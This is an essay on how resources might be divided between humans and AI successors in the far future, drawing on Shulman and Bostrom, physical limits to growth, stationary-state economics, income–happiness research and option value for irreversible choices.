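Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, policy B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For a utilitarian who adds up well-being, C is about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C may also be at least 90% as good as A from an ordinary human point of view, because total resources would be so large.

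They do not derive the 90%, as *Questions about and Objections* complains, and it depends on how quickly additional resources lose their value to people. Suppose that every tenfold increase is worth the same. If humans could at most have *M* times their present energy use, then 0.01% of that maximum gives them

*1 − 4 / log₁₀ M*

of the greatest possible improvement over today. With the Sun's output as the total, the result is 70%. It rises to 84% for the Milky Way and 88% for the affectable universe. Shulman and Bostrom's figure is therefore reasonable for very large totals, provided people's gains level off this quickly. If value instead grew with the square root of resources, C would be only 1% as good as A.

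The table also includes the case of a freeze at present energy use, with the starlight of the affectable universe as the total. Its figures are calculated assuming that super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans and that each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to people.

| Policy | Human share | Total well-being, compared with B | Human improvement, compared with A |
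|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | At most 0.1% | 100% |
| B | None | 100% | Humanity dies out |
| Freeze | About 5 × 10⁻³⁴ of the total | Almost exactly 100% | None |
| C | 0.01% | About 99.99% | 88% |

C is a much better compromise than a freeze. Moving from a freeze to C takes one part in ten thousand of the resources from the successors and gives humans most of what they could ever gain. Shulman and Bostrom recommend aiming for C partly as a hedge against moral error and partly because it could reduce conflict. Both reasons count against a freeze as well as against B.

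AI Frontiers objects that under C "humans get to live in a terrarium". If C covered the whole affectable universe, the terrarium would have as much starlight as 100,000 Milky Ways. More seriously, AI Frontiers objects that supporters of C might abandon humans if they could not satisfy both sides. Shulman and Bostrom also think such an arrangement is harder to keep stable than to describe.

C could be disastrous if it applied too early. 0.01% of today's energy supply would give each person about a quarter of a watt. Even 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would be slightly less energy than people use now. A safe version of C would guarantee people at least what they have now until the total had grown more than 10,000-fold.

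### From one star to one galaxy

Suppose humans already have the Sun's entire output and ask for the rest of the Milky Way. As with Bostrom's preserve, they would be asking for a tiny fraction of the starlight within reach, about a billionth. But the galaxy's stars could power about 2 × 10³⁶ minds at 20 watts each, or about 2.5 × 10²⁶ for every person alive today.

A utilitarian who adds up well-being without limit judges a loss by its absolute size. A famine that kills a million people is no less bad because the world's population is large, and losing a galaxy of happy minds would be no less bad because a billion times as much well-being exists elsewhere. On this view, Haggstrom was right that Bostrom's "small preserve" is a huge sacrifice. But this utilitarian must also count the trillion minds that present human energy use could support, and so must reject the freeze too.

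On theories that put an upper limit on value, the fraction is a better guide, though still a rough one. Under the saturation view, a galaxy of near-copies would add almost nothing once the successors had a billion similar galaxies, but a galaxy of new types of experience could still add a lot.

Fractions also matter when people must compromise between moral theories or between groups. Each side can compare what it would receive with the best and worst it might have had, without first agreeing on a common unit of value. By that measure, giving up a billionth of the resources is a small concession. But someone who is merely uncertain which theory is true may not reason this way. Shulman and Bostrom note that under some methods for handling moral uncertainty, super-beneficiaries would still receive everything, even if one doubted that this was best, while under others existing people would receive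 something.

The fraction seems to me the better measure for a division that people with different values have to accept, because the absolute measure assumes a theory that many of them reject. Supporters of a freeze face a difficulty on either measure. If they object to the absolute size of the loss from leaving humans a galaxy, they must explain why humans may keep Earth. If they accept the loss from leaving humans Earth because it is a tiny fraction of the total, they have little reason to refuse them a galaxy, which is also a tiny fraction.

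Under rights-based theories, the question is whether reserving a galaxy for humans would wrong anyone, and the answer depends on whether minds already live there. Some philosophers hold that we have moral reason to make people happy but none to create more happy people. On that view, reserving an empty galaxy for humans does not wrong the 2 × 10³⁶ minds who might have lived there. Existing successors could still lose something, since they might have used its energy to think faster or live longer. Once minds live there, giving the galaxy to humans would mean evicting them or cutting off their power, and each would have a complaint.

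## Whether growth must end

A different objection to an open-ended claim is that nobody could honour it, because growth has to stop somewhere. This is correct if growth means using a steady percentage more energy and matter every year. At familiar rates, people would reach physical limits within centuries, though those limits are far above what people use today.

### Energy use and waste heat

Something that grows by 2.3% a year becomes ten times larger each century. The time it takes to grow by a factor of *M* is therefore

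*t = 100 × log₁₀ M* years.

The physicist Tom Murphy assumed that energy use would grow by 2.3% a year in a 2011 post on his blog, Do the Math, which he updated in *Limits to economic growth* (2022). The rate is realistic, since the Energy Institute reports a six-fold rise in energy demand over 75 years, or about 2.4% a year. Murphy calculates that if humanity starts at 18 trillion watts, its power use would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth in just over 400 years, the Sun's whole output in 1,300 years, and the output of the galaxy's stars 1,100 years after that. Doubling the starting figure would bring each date forward by only 30 years.

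Part of the past growth came from population growth, as the population more than tripled over those 75 years. Energy use per person rose by only about 80%, or 0.8% a year, which is the more relevant rate if population stays level.

| Energy use equal to | Multiple of present use | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 0.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | about 9,000 | 400 | 1,100 |
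| The Sun's output | 2 × 10¹³ | 1,300 | 3,800 |
| The Milky Way's starlight | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2,400 | 7,000 |
| Starlight of the affectable universe | 2 × 10³³ | 3,300 | 9,600 |

Nobody could keep to the times in the last two rows at either growth rate because, as Murphy points out, light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

People could use nuclear fusion instead of sunlight, but then waste heat becomes a problem. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, so Earth would warm until it gave off as much as it took in. In Murphy's simplified model, the surface temperature in kelvin is

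*T = [(S + p) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33*.

*S* is the sunlight Earth absorbs, about 960 watts per square metre of the disc facing the Sun, and *p* is the heat people release, measured over the same area. The constant *σ* relates temperature to radiation, and the 33 degrees account for the greenhouse effect.

At present *p* is about 0.15, which warms Earth by a hundredth of a degree. Warming would reach 0.1 °C if energy use grew tenfold, about 1 °C if it grew a hundredfold and about 9 °C if it grew a thousandfold. After just over 400 years of growth at 2.3% a year, the surface would reach the boiling point of water. Actual warming would probably be greater at each step, because the model keeps the greenhouse effect constant, whereas warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas.

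Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, reach a similar result for an economy growing at 2% a year. They set a very permissive limit of 7 °C of total warming from greenhouse gases and waste heat. Even with fusion power on a massive scale, the economy would reach that limit within a few centuries at best, and further growth would have to take place in space.

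If successors ran enormous fusion-powered computers on Earth, the waste heat would leave people less room to increase their own energy use without overheating the planet. An agreement guaranteeing people a quantity of energy would therefore also need to limit the heat that others release. Solar power would add much less heat, since Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway.

Murphy doesn't expect humanity to come near these limits. He thinks energy use may peak within decades as fossil fuels run down, and he sees continuing damage to ecosystems as a sign that today's scale is already unsustainable. If he is right, freezing human activity at its present scale would not be safe either. People would have to obtain energy and materials in less damaging ways, or use less of them.

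### The speed of light

Moving into space would not allow exponential growth to continue for long. Suppose a civilisation already uses the Sun's entire output and grows by 2% a year. The affectable universe gives off about 10²⁰ times as much light as the Sun, so the civilisation would need all of it after

*ln(10²⁰) / ln(1.02) ≈ 2,300 years*.

If we count stars instead of starlight, the estimate is 2,400 to 2,700 years. After about 2,500 years, then, the civilisation would need every star it could ever reach, but its fastest ships would still be in our part of the Milky Way.

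The speed of light sets a general limit on growth. After *t* years, a civilisation expanding in all directions at light speed *c* has reached a sphere with volume

*V = (4/3)π(ct)³*.

If resources are spread evenly, the amount within reach grows with the cube of time. Dividing the yearly increase by the total gives a growth rate of

*(dV/dt) / V = 3/t*.

The growth rate is 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.03% after 10,000. By then, the next doubling would take 2,600 years. An economy that uses only a little of what it can reach may grow faster, but only until it catches up with the expanding sphere.

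Ord (2024) mentions the same cubic limit in *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes*, which is about what machines could ever compute. He adds that if the affectable universe allows only a finite number of possibilities, even growth by a constant amount each year would have to end.

The cubic limit also overstates possible growth within the galaxy. The Milky Way's disc is only about 1,000 light years thick, so travellers would soon run out of new stars above and below them. The number within reach would then grow roughly with the square of time, at a proportional rate of *2/t*. After that, they would have to cross the nearly empty space between galaxies.

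However, a low growth rate can still add a large amount. Near the Sun there are about 0.004 stars per cubic light year. After 500 years of expansion at light speed, the sphere would contain about 2 million stars and be growing by 0.6%, or more than 12,000 stars, a year. If a steady human population received 1% of the new stars, it would gain about 120 a year.

Successors face the same limit but could reach it much sooner. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, calculates that an economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds it very unlikely that fundamental physical limits would prevent such rapid growth this century. If humans held a fixed amount during such growth, their share of the total could become negligible within a human lifetime.

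### Growth without more matter

People value many things that need very little matter, such as songs, friendships and mathematical proofs. The economy might therefore keep growing after energy use levels off.

The economist Bryan Caplan made this argument on the blog site Econlib (2009). He wrote that economics is about "value, not matter", and that everyone could one day preside over their own simulated utopia. Another economist, Robin Hanson, replied in *Limits to growth* (2009) with a calculation that the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) quotes. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years, and 10,000 years of growth at that rate would multiply it by about 10²⁰⁰. The galaxy contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

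Caplan answered in a second Econlib post by imagining a universe with one person and one excellent virtual reality machine, in which anything the person thinks of happens. He asked why this person's standard of living should not count as infinitely higher than ours.

A good reply from one of Caplan's readers is that endless wishes may have only a finite total value. If the first wish is worth one unit, the second half a unit, the third a quarter and so on, all of them together are worth just two units.

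Karnofsky uses a lower growth rate than Hanson, 2% a year. At that rate, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

Some readers objected that better ideas could keep improving life without more matter. In a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky agrees that this is conceivable. If people valued a single new experience at 10⁷¹ times the world's current annual output, one person having it would be enough for the economy to grow by that much.

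To show how strange that would be, Karnofsky supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. He then imagines one person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a "perfect year" in which every second is that good. Growth at 2% would reach the total value of those years after about 9,000 years. (He says 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, an error that adds only 116 years at 2% growth.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be about 20 billion times better than perfect.

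Karnofsky argues from the number of atoms that growth must end, but says he never meant this as a mathematical proof. The argument assumes a limit to how much value each atom can support, and nobody knows what that limit is. Even if it were a trillion times higher than expected, though, growth at 2% a year could continue for only about 1,400 more years.

The limit may also depend on what kind of mind values the innovations. In a discussion on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, readers quote him as claiming that within a million years innovation will have almost stopped adding value for "creatures like us". After that, he expects the economy to grow only as fast as its expanding sphere of resources. If enhanced people could keep benefiting from innovation for longer, a ban on enhancement would make growth end sooner.

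Murphy argues separately that growth would stop much earlier, perhaps within a century of energy use levelling off. Suppose half the economy depends on physical resources when their supply stops growing. If the whole economy still grows tenfold each century, the physical share falls from 50% to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would become almost free, and Murphy objects that one person could then buy them all and raise the price.

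That would take much longer than he suggests. With 8 billion people on equal incomes, the physical part of the economy would have to fall to one part in 8 billion of the total before a single person's income could buy it, which would take about 960 years. Even then, laws against monopolies or a guaranteed ration for everyone could prevent the purchase. Murphy is more convincing about efficiency. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of the energy they use into useful work, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light.

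Computing has far more room to improve. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who compared a computer performing 10¹⁰ operations a second with the theoretical limit for one kilogram of matter, about 10⁵¹. No practical machine is likely to approach that limit. If computing power doubled every two years, it would reach the limit in about 250 years, so exponential growth would still end fairly soon. But people could run vastly more computation than they do now without using any more matter.

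### The very distant future

The physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Time without end* (1979), thought that life could slow down as the universe cooled and so continue forever on the finite energy left after the stars burn out.

Dyson assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not on what it is made of. A colder mind's speed of thought would fall in proportion to its temperature *T*, but its rate of energy use would fall in proportion to *T²*. Each unit of energy would therefore support more experience in a colder mind.

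A very cold mind would have trouble getting rid of its waste heat, so Dyson proposed that it should hibernate for longer and longer periods. Suppose temperature falls with time as *t⁻ᵖ*, and the fraction of time spent awake falls at the same rate. Then

*total experience ∝ ∫ t⁻²ᵖ dt* and *total energy ∝ ∫ t⁻³ᵖ dt*.

Total experience is infinite if *p* is 1/2 or less, and total energy use is finite if *p* is more than 1/3. If *p* is 0.4, for example, a finite stock of energy would support an endless life.

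Two other physicists, Krauss and Starkman, argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that this would fail. If dark energy has a constant density, space can never cool below a minimum temperature slightly above absolute zero. A mind could stay colder than its surroundings only by spending energy on refrigeration, so it could not keep cooling forever.

Krauss and Starkman think Dyson's plan would fail even without dark energy. The alarm clock that wakes the hibernating mind would eventually break. A mind with finite memory would also have to erase old information to think new thoughts, and erasing information produces heat.

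According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson later showed that his main argument could hold if the minds ran on analogue rather than digital computers. But his scenario fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts, so Krauss and Starkman have the better case on current evidence. They estimate that beings with metabolisms like ours could in principle last more than 10⁵⁰ years, though matter might decay before then. The universe is now about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

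### What an open-ended claim could promise

An agreement should not promise humans a fixed rate of growth, because their successors would eventually be unable to provide it. If humans were entitled to 2% more energy each year, starting from present use, they could demand all the sunlight reaching Earth after about 460 years and the Sun's entire output after about 1,550. After about 2,800 years they could demand the Milky Way's entire output, though nobody could have reached most of the galaxy by then.

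AI successors could keep a promise not to limit humanity's growth below what physics allows. People could then go on learning, improving their lives and using more resources when they found good uses for them, even as percentage growth in their use of energy and matter slowed towards zero.

Even if growth has to stop eventually, that is no reason to stop it now, just as we wouldn't stop a child's growth at age five because it will end eventually. The physics gives no reason to stop at today's scale, even for people who never leave Earth. Based on Murphy's figures, solar panels with 20% efficiency on a twentieth of the land would supply about 18 times as much energy as people use now. If people instead used fusion to get ten times as much energy as today, the waste heat would probably warm Earth by less than half a degree.

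## Living standards in an economy that no longer grows

Suppose AI successors hold humanity to a fixed budget of energy and matter, large enough for everyone to live decently. Economists use the term "stationary state" for an economy whose capital and population no longer grow, and they have argued for two centuries about whether life in one would be good.

Early economists mostly dreaded the end of growth. Adam Smith assumed that ordinary people in a stationary economy would always be short of things. John Stuart Mill, in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), thought that such an economy would probably be a considerable improvement on the England he knew. He believed that rich countries already produced enough and needed to distribute it better, for example by limiting how much anyone could inherit. Labour-saving machines had so far mostly allowed more people to live the same life of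 drudgery, but he thought they could shorten the working day if the population stayed steady. Mill concluded that an end to growth in capital and population "implies no stationary state of human improvement".

The economist Herman Daly later revived the idea. He argued that nothing physical can grow forever in a finite world, but he did not extend this claim to nonphysical things. A constant stock of physical wealth can also improve, since people can replace a worn-out hospital with a better one of the same size.

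Mill's argument supports a static reserve less than it first appears to. He thought poorer countries still needed to produce more, so a budget fixed at today's total would be too small by his standards unless rich countries gave up much of what they have. He also hoped people would choose to stop growing "long before necessity compels them to it", but in a reserve the successors would force them to stop.

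He made one exception, for countries that needed to keep up with their neighbours to stay independent. Humans living beside AI successors would be too far behind for a somewhat larger economy to protect them, so their safety would have to depend on the successors' restraint.

### Saving for later generations

The philosopher John Rawls took up Mill's idea in his theory of justice, as Picchio (2024) explains in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*. Rawls asks what rules people would choose if they did not know their place in society or which generation they belonged to. He thinks they would want early generations to save part of what they produce so that later ones can support just institutions. Once those institutions are secure, each generation only has to maintain what it inherited. Justice does not entitle its children to be richer than their parents, and Rawls suspects that great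 wealth would do them more harm than good.

Picchio argues that the same people would choose permanent growth. In his illustration, a society that never saves stays at an income of 2. Under Rawls's rule, the first generation gets 1, the second 3 and all later ones 5. If saving never stops, the third generation gets only 4, but later ones get more than 5. Picchio thinks people should aim for the best possible result when they cannot estimate the odds and face no disastrous outcome.

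That is a risky way to choose. It seems to favour keeping every generation but the last at 1 so that the last can be extremely rich, and Picchio avoids this only by arguing that nobody choosing the rules could imagine belonging to a last generation. His appeal to fairness is more persuasive. Each generation benefits from its predecessors' savings, so each should add something for its successors. But it could add knowledge instead of savings, and Picchio notes that technology is arguably a more important source of growth than saving.

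Both philosophers discuss what people owe their own children. A reserve raises the separate question of whether someone else may stop people from growing richer. Rawls refused to require growth partly because he thought people should be free to choose their work and how hard they do it. That freedom also allows a society to work harder and save more. So Rawls's view counts against a human claim to ever more resources from the successors, but it gives the successors no reason to forbid improvements that people can make with what they have.

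### Tolerance, rank and crowding

In *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy*, the economist Benjamin Friedman (2007) gives a better reason to fear a stationary economy. He argues that people judge their living standards partly against their own past and partly against other people's, and that doing well by one comparison makes the other matter less to them. When most people are getting richer, they worry less about staying ahead of immigrants, minorities and the poor, but if incomes stagnate, they can feel successful only by doing better than someone else.

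Friedman finds the pattern in several countries. The United States passed harsh immigration laws in 1921 and 1924, after two downturns, and replaced them in 1965, during what was then its longest expansion. The Nazi Party won less than 3% of the German vote in 1928, before the Depression. He admits exceptions, the largest being the United States in the 1930s, where the Depression strengthened democracy. China has since become another exception, because Friedman thought in 2007 that it would probably move towards democracy if its rapid growth continued, but it grew quickly for many more years and is still a one-party state.

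Friedman's cases also involve people who expected to get richer and were disappointed, so they are an imperfect guide to a society that had planned to stop growing. His mechanism requires only that people live better than they used to, which better medicine or a shorter working week could achieve without additional matter. His argument is therefore much stronger against a reserve where life stops improving than against one where only the supply of matter is fixed.

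Comparison with others could still cause trouble. Friedman thinks the Soviet bloc collapsed partly because its citizens realised how far they had fallen behind the West. In 1990, Polish living standards were about an eighth of West Germany's. People in a reserve would fall much further behind the successors. They might not mind if the successors spent their wealth on things no human wants, but they would probably mind if people who had left the reserve were living for centuries in good health.

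In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes (1930) distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what others have from needs that come from wanting to be superior to others. He thought the first kind could soon be satisfied, but the second might have no limit. He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and that a fifteen-hour working week might then be enough. Incomes in the richest countries have risen about as much as he expected, but few people there work as little as fifteen hours a week.

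Competition for scarce goods may be part of the reason. The economist Fred Hirsch called such goods "positional" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). His definition, quoted in Donald Hirsch's *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on*, covers goods that are scarce in themselves or that society makes scarce, and goods that crowding spoils. The book's publisher, Routledge, gives a Rembrandt painting as an example, in contrast to material goods such as flushing toilets and high-quality food. The encyclopedia entry *Positional economy* points out that higher productivity cannot make everyone the president of the company.

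Growth could never have given everyone a high rank, so people would lose nothing in that respect when it ended. More territory can relieve crowding, however. Earth has less than two hectares of land per person, including deserts and ice. A steady population would help protect the solitude and wild places that Mill valued, but popular coasts would still get busier if everyone could afford to travel. Habitats in space could provide new coastline, but not a second Venice. A fixed territory would therefore limit living standards, even for people who already have all the food and housing they want. It would limit them more if successors could buy land inside it.

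### How much more income would add

Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that every doubling adds the same amount. If *c* is a person's income and *c₀* is a starting income, their gain in well-being, counted in doublings, is

*u = log₂(c / c₀)*.

The table starts at $15,000 a year.

| Income | Gain so far, in doublings | Value of an extra $1,000, in doublings |
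|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 0 | 0.093 |
| $30,000 | 1 | 0.047 |
| $60,000 | 2 | 0.024 |
| $120,000 | 3 | 0.012 |
| $240,000 | 4 | 0.006 |

The fourth doubling is worth as much as the first but costs eight times as much. The table also supports Mill's emphasis on distribution. Even without growth, if someone on $240,000 gives $15,000 to someone on $15,000, the recipient's income doubles and the giver loses less than a tenth of a doubling. But a logarithm never levels off, so this assumption cannot by itself justify a ceiling on human living standards.

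In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income between $60,000 and $90,000. Matthew Killingsworth later found no such plateau, and he and Kahneman worked together to find out why their results differed. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed Killingsworth's data from 33,391 employed American adults. A phone app had asked them how they felt at that moment, typically three times a day for several weeks, and collected about 1.7 million answers.

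Average happiness rose with the logarithm of income well beyond $200,000. Happiness levelled off at about $100,000 only among the least happy 15–20% of people, perhaps because money does little to relieve bereavement or depression. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rose faster above $100,000.

Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, doubts even the limited plateau. Killingsworth and colleagues had assumed a threshold at $100,000 and compared the slopes on either side. When Arslan estimated the curve's shape from the data instead, he found only weak evidence of flattening, and too little data above $200,000 to tell whether it occurs. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* also uses algorithms to fit the shape, drawing on surveys from Germany, Britain and the polling company Gallup, and the resulting curves are close to logarithmic.

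Income has a small effect on mood. Median happiness was only about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000, or 1.2 points per doubling of income. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income affected mood less than a third as much as a headache did.

Differences in life satisfaction look larger. Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compares 33,269 Americans with two groups of wealthy people, one of 2,129 and one of 49. People on low incomes averaged just above 4 on a 7-point scale, and the wealthiest groups averaged close to 6, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports that the wealthy groups were also significantly happier than people earning over $500,000.

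The evidence about the very richest people is thin. The group of 49 appears to be the one Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues describe, which other researchers drew from the 1983 Forbes list of the richest Americans. All these comparisons are between different people, so they do not show that money made anyone happier. Donnelly and colleagues mention a study of 137 lottery winners who won about $200,000 on average. Those who won more had more mental stress in the first year and slightly better well-being after two years.

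We can't infer much from this about incomes far above today's, because the main study covers about four doublings of income. If living standards rose in step with energy use, using all the sunlight that reaches Earth would allow about 13 doublings, which would add 16 points at the same rate. Using the Sun's whole output would allow 44 doublings and add 54 points. That would take the median person past the top of the scale, so either the curve flattens at some point or the scale stops measuring what matters.

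The studies may also overstate what people would gain if everyone became richer together. Rich people have high rank and can pay others to work for them, and not everyone can have these advantages at once. *Economic development and emotional well-being* recounts the economist Richard Easterlin's observation that American life satisfaction showed no clear upward trend despite decades of growth. Two possible explanations are that people compare themselves with others and that they get used to what they have. But people don't get used to everything, and *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* cites evidence that unemployment can have lasting effects on well-being.

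Income studies also err in the other direction, because they measure only the value of things money can already buy. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest people in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that a cheap course of antibiotics would probably cure today. Comparing rich and poor people in 1836 could not have shown what antibiotics would be worth.

### Improvements that need only knowledge

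Living standards can rise with little additional energy or material when the improvement comes mainly from new knowledge, as it did with antibiotics. If successors give humans the resources for larger homes or more travel, they can no longer use those resources themselves, but they can share a cure and still have it. Mill hoped that scientific discoveries would become "the common property of the species", and humans and their successors could share them just as easily.

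So the argument that the successors would use resources better cannot justify withholding a cure they already know. It is only slightly stronger if they would have to do the research specially for humans. A billion digital researchers running on 20 watts each would use about a thousandth of the energy humanity uses now, or one part in 2 × 10¹⁶ of the Sun's output. Even someone who judges losses by their absolute size would have to weigh that energy against better health for 8 billion people and everyone born after them.

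Successors might also withhold knowledge because it is dangerous or because people may value finding some things out for themselves. Methods for designing vaccines, for example, could help someone design a pathogen. That danger would justify withholding particular methods, but successors could often supply the finished vaccine instead. People who want to make their own discoveries could agree to wait for some answers, but few patients would want to wait for a cure.

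The material improvements take more resources, but the early ones would still need little by the successors' standards. Doubling human energy use ten times would take about one part in 20 billion of the Sun's output, though most of the extra energy would have to be used away from Earth because of waste heat. If incomes also doubled ten times and happiness kept rising at the rate in Killingsworth's data, people would gain about 12 points on the 100-point scale, more than twice the gap between Americans with incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

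Cures can also create a demand for space. In a steady population, the number of births each year is the population divided by the average lifespan. A steady population of 8 billion would have about 108 million births a year if people lived 74 years on average, but only 8 million if they lived 1,000. Successors could share a cure for ageing while giving up almost nothing, but people who wanted both very long lives and as many children as today would eventually need more territory.

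## Option value and irreversible allocation

People who are content with Earth today may want more territory later, for example if very long lives make room scarce. By then the successors may have used the nearest regions irreversibly. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open until one knows more "option value". Option value gives humans a reason to ask that resources stay available, even those they could not yet use well.

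### How economists define it

Arrow and Fisher (1974) set out the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, using the development of natural land. Henry (1974) did so in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner who builds the road cannot get the forest back, but one who waits a year can still build the road and will know more by then about what the forest is worth.

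Planners usually replace each uncertain value with its average and choose the option with the highest total. Henry showed that planners who do this take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk, because the averages leave out their ability to react to what they learn. People seem to understand this in practice. In a laboratory experiment, *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found that subjects who expected more information took less irreversible positions in the meantime.

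Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives an exact definition for a choice over two periods. To apply it here, let *h* be the value of human use of a region in the second period, which nobody knows at the start, and let *s* be the value of the successors' use. Then

*option value = E[max(h, s)] − max(E[h], s)*,

where *E* means the average over all possibilities. The first term is the average result of learning *h* and then picking the better use. The second is the result of picking whichever use looks better on average. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns *h* can always ignore it. If there is nothing to learn, the difference is zero and waiting gains nothing.

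Environmental economists often write "quasi-option value" instead of "option value." The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that in their field the shorter term refers to a different value, which depends on people's dislike of risk and can be negative.

### A region over two periods

Suppose the successors could start using a region now, irreversibly, and get 10 units of value from it in each of two periods. Humans could not use it until the second period, when their use would be worth 60 units with probability 0.3 or 2 units with probability 0.7. Everyone will learn which before the second period begins.

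| Policy | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successors use the region irreversibly | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Commit the region to humans now | 0 | 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 2 = 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Hold it idle, then choose the better use | 0 | 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25 | 25 |
| Successors use it reversibly, then choose the better use | 10 | 25 | 35 |

Of the two immediate commitments, giving the region to the successors is better, since 20 is more than 19.4. Waiting is better than either. It loses the 10 units the successors would have produced in the first period, but it gives humans the region if their use turns out to be worth 60 and gives it to the successors otherwise.

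By Fisher's definition, the option value is 25 − 19.4, or 5.6. The net gain from waiting is only 5, because the best alternative was worth 20. Fisher treated these two measures as equivalent, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that they can differ. The first is the value of learning, which is what information adds once people have decided to wait, and it can be positive even when they should not wait. If the successors could get 16 units from the first period instead of 10, learning would still be worth 5.6, but immediate use would yield 26, more than the 25 from waiting. According to Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher accepted this and never claimed that an irreversible action must be wrong.

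How likely must the high value be to justify waiting? If the successors would get *D₁* in the first period and *D₂* in the second, and the high value of human use is *H*, the break-even probability is

*p = D₁ / (H − D₂)*.

In the example this is 10/50, or 0.2. The required probability falls in proportion to the loss from delay. If that loss were 0.1 units instead of 10, a chance of one in 500 would be enough.

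A short delay could sacrifice very little on a cosmic scale, since a 1,000-year wait like the one Nesov suggests would put only about 3,000 of 20 billion galaxies out of reach. A chance of about one in 7 million that human use would turn out to be worth twice as much as the successors' use would be enough to justify that loss. This estimate treats all galaxies as equal and ignores the starlight that goes unused during the wait. Even with a threshold this low, each further 1,000-year wait is justified only while people are still learning something that could change the decision.

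Nobody can measure the option value of a galaxy, and estimates from ordinary environmental decisions vary widely. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than properly pricing the forests' global benefits. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing immediately instead of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of the average amount people would pay.

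Fisher and Hanemann describe option value as a correction to a calculation that used averages where it should have allowed for learning. It is not an extra good that humans own, so those who have already counted the 25 units from waiting cannot add another 5.6 for option value to their claim.

### Reversible use while waiting

The best policy in the table lets the successors use the region until people know what it is worth to them. The successors lose nothing in the first period, so the break-even probability falls to zero. If reversible and irreversible use produce the same amount in the meantime, any chance that human use will prove better makes reversible use the better choice.

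Some uses of a region are much easier to reverse than others. Starlight that nobody collects is lost anyway, so successors who collect it for a thousand years take nothing from whoever collects it afterwards. If they burn a stock of fuel, though, nobody can use it later. Settlement may be the hardest to reverse, since new minds living in the region would have a strong complaint against eviction.

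Suppose clearing the region for humans reduces the total value by *R*. Since this happens only 30% of the time, reversible use is worth 35 − 0.3*R* on average. If *R* is above about 33, leaving the region idle would have been better. If *R* reaches 50, clearing loses as much value as humans would gain over the successors' use, so nobody would do it, and the supposedly reversible use becomes permanent.

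Successors would control *R* while they used the region. They could make *R* very high by filling the region with new minds, perhaps without intending to keep humans out. An agreement on reversible use would therefore need to restrict what successors could build and whom they could create there.

*Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (2024) analyses a similar problem, in which a buyer chooses between a familiar product and an unfamiliar one that can be exchanged for a fee. The higher the fee, the more the buyer investigates before choosing. By the same reasoning, successors could start collecting starlight almost at once but should investigate for much longer before settling a region.

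### Who makes the later choice

All these totals hold only if whoever decides in the second period picks the better use, which is a large assumption when both sides want the region.

| Who decides in the second period | If the region was idle | If successors used it reversibly |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who picks the better use | 25 | 35 |
| Humans, who always choose themselves | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Successors, who always choose themselves | 10 | 20 |

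If humans always allocate the region to themselves, the value of holding it idle falls back to 19.4, the same as committing it to them at the start. They keep the region even when it is worth 2 to them and 10 to the successors. The loss is greater if the successors always allocate it to themselves, because the region stands idle for a whole period and then goes to them anyway.

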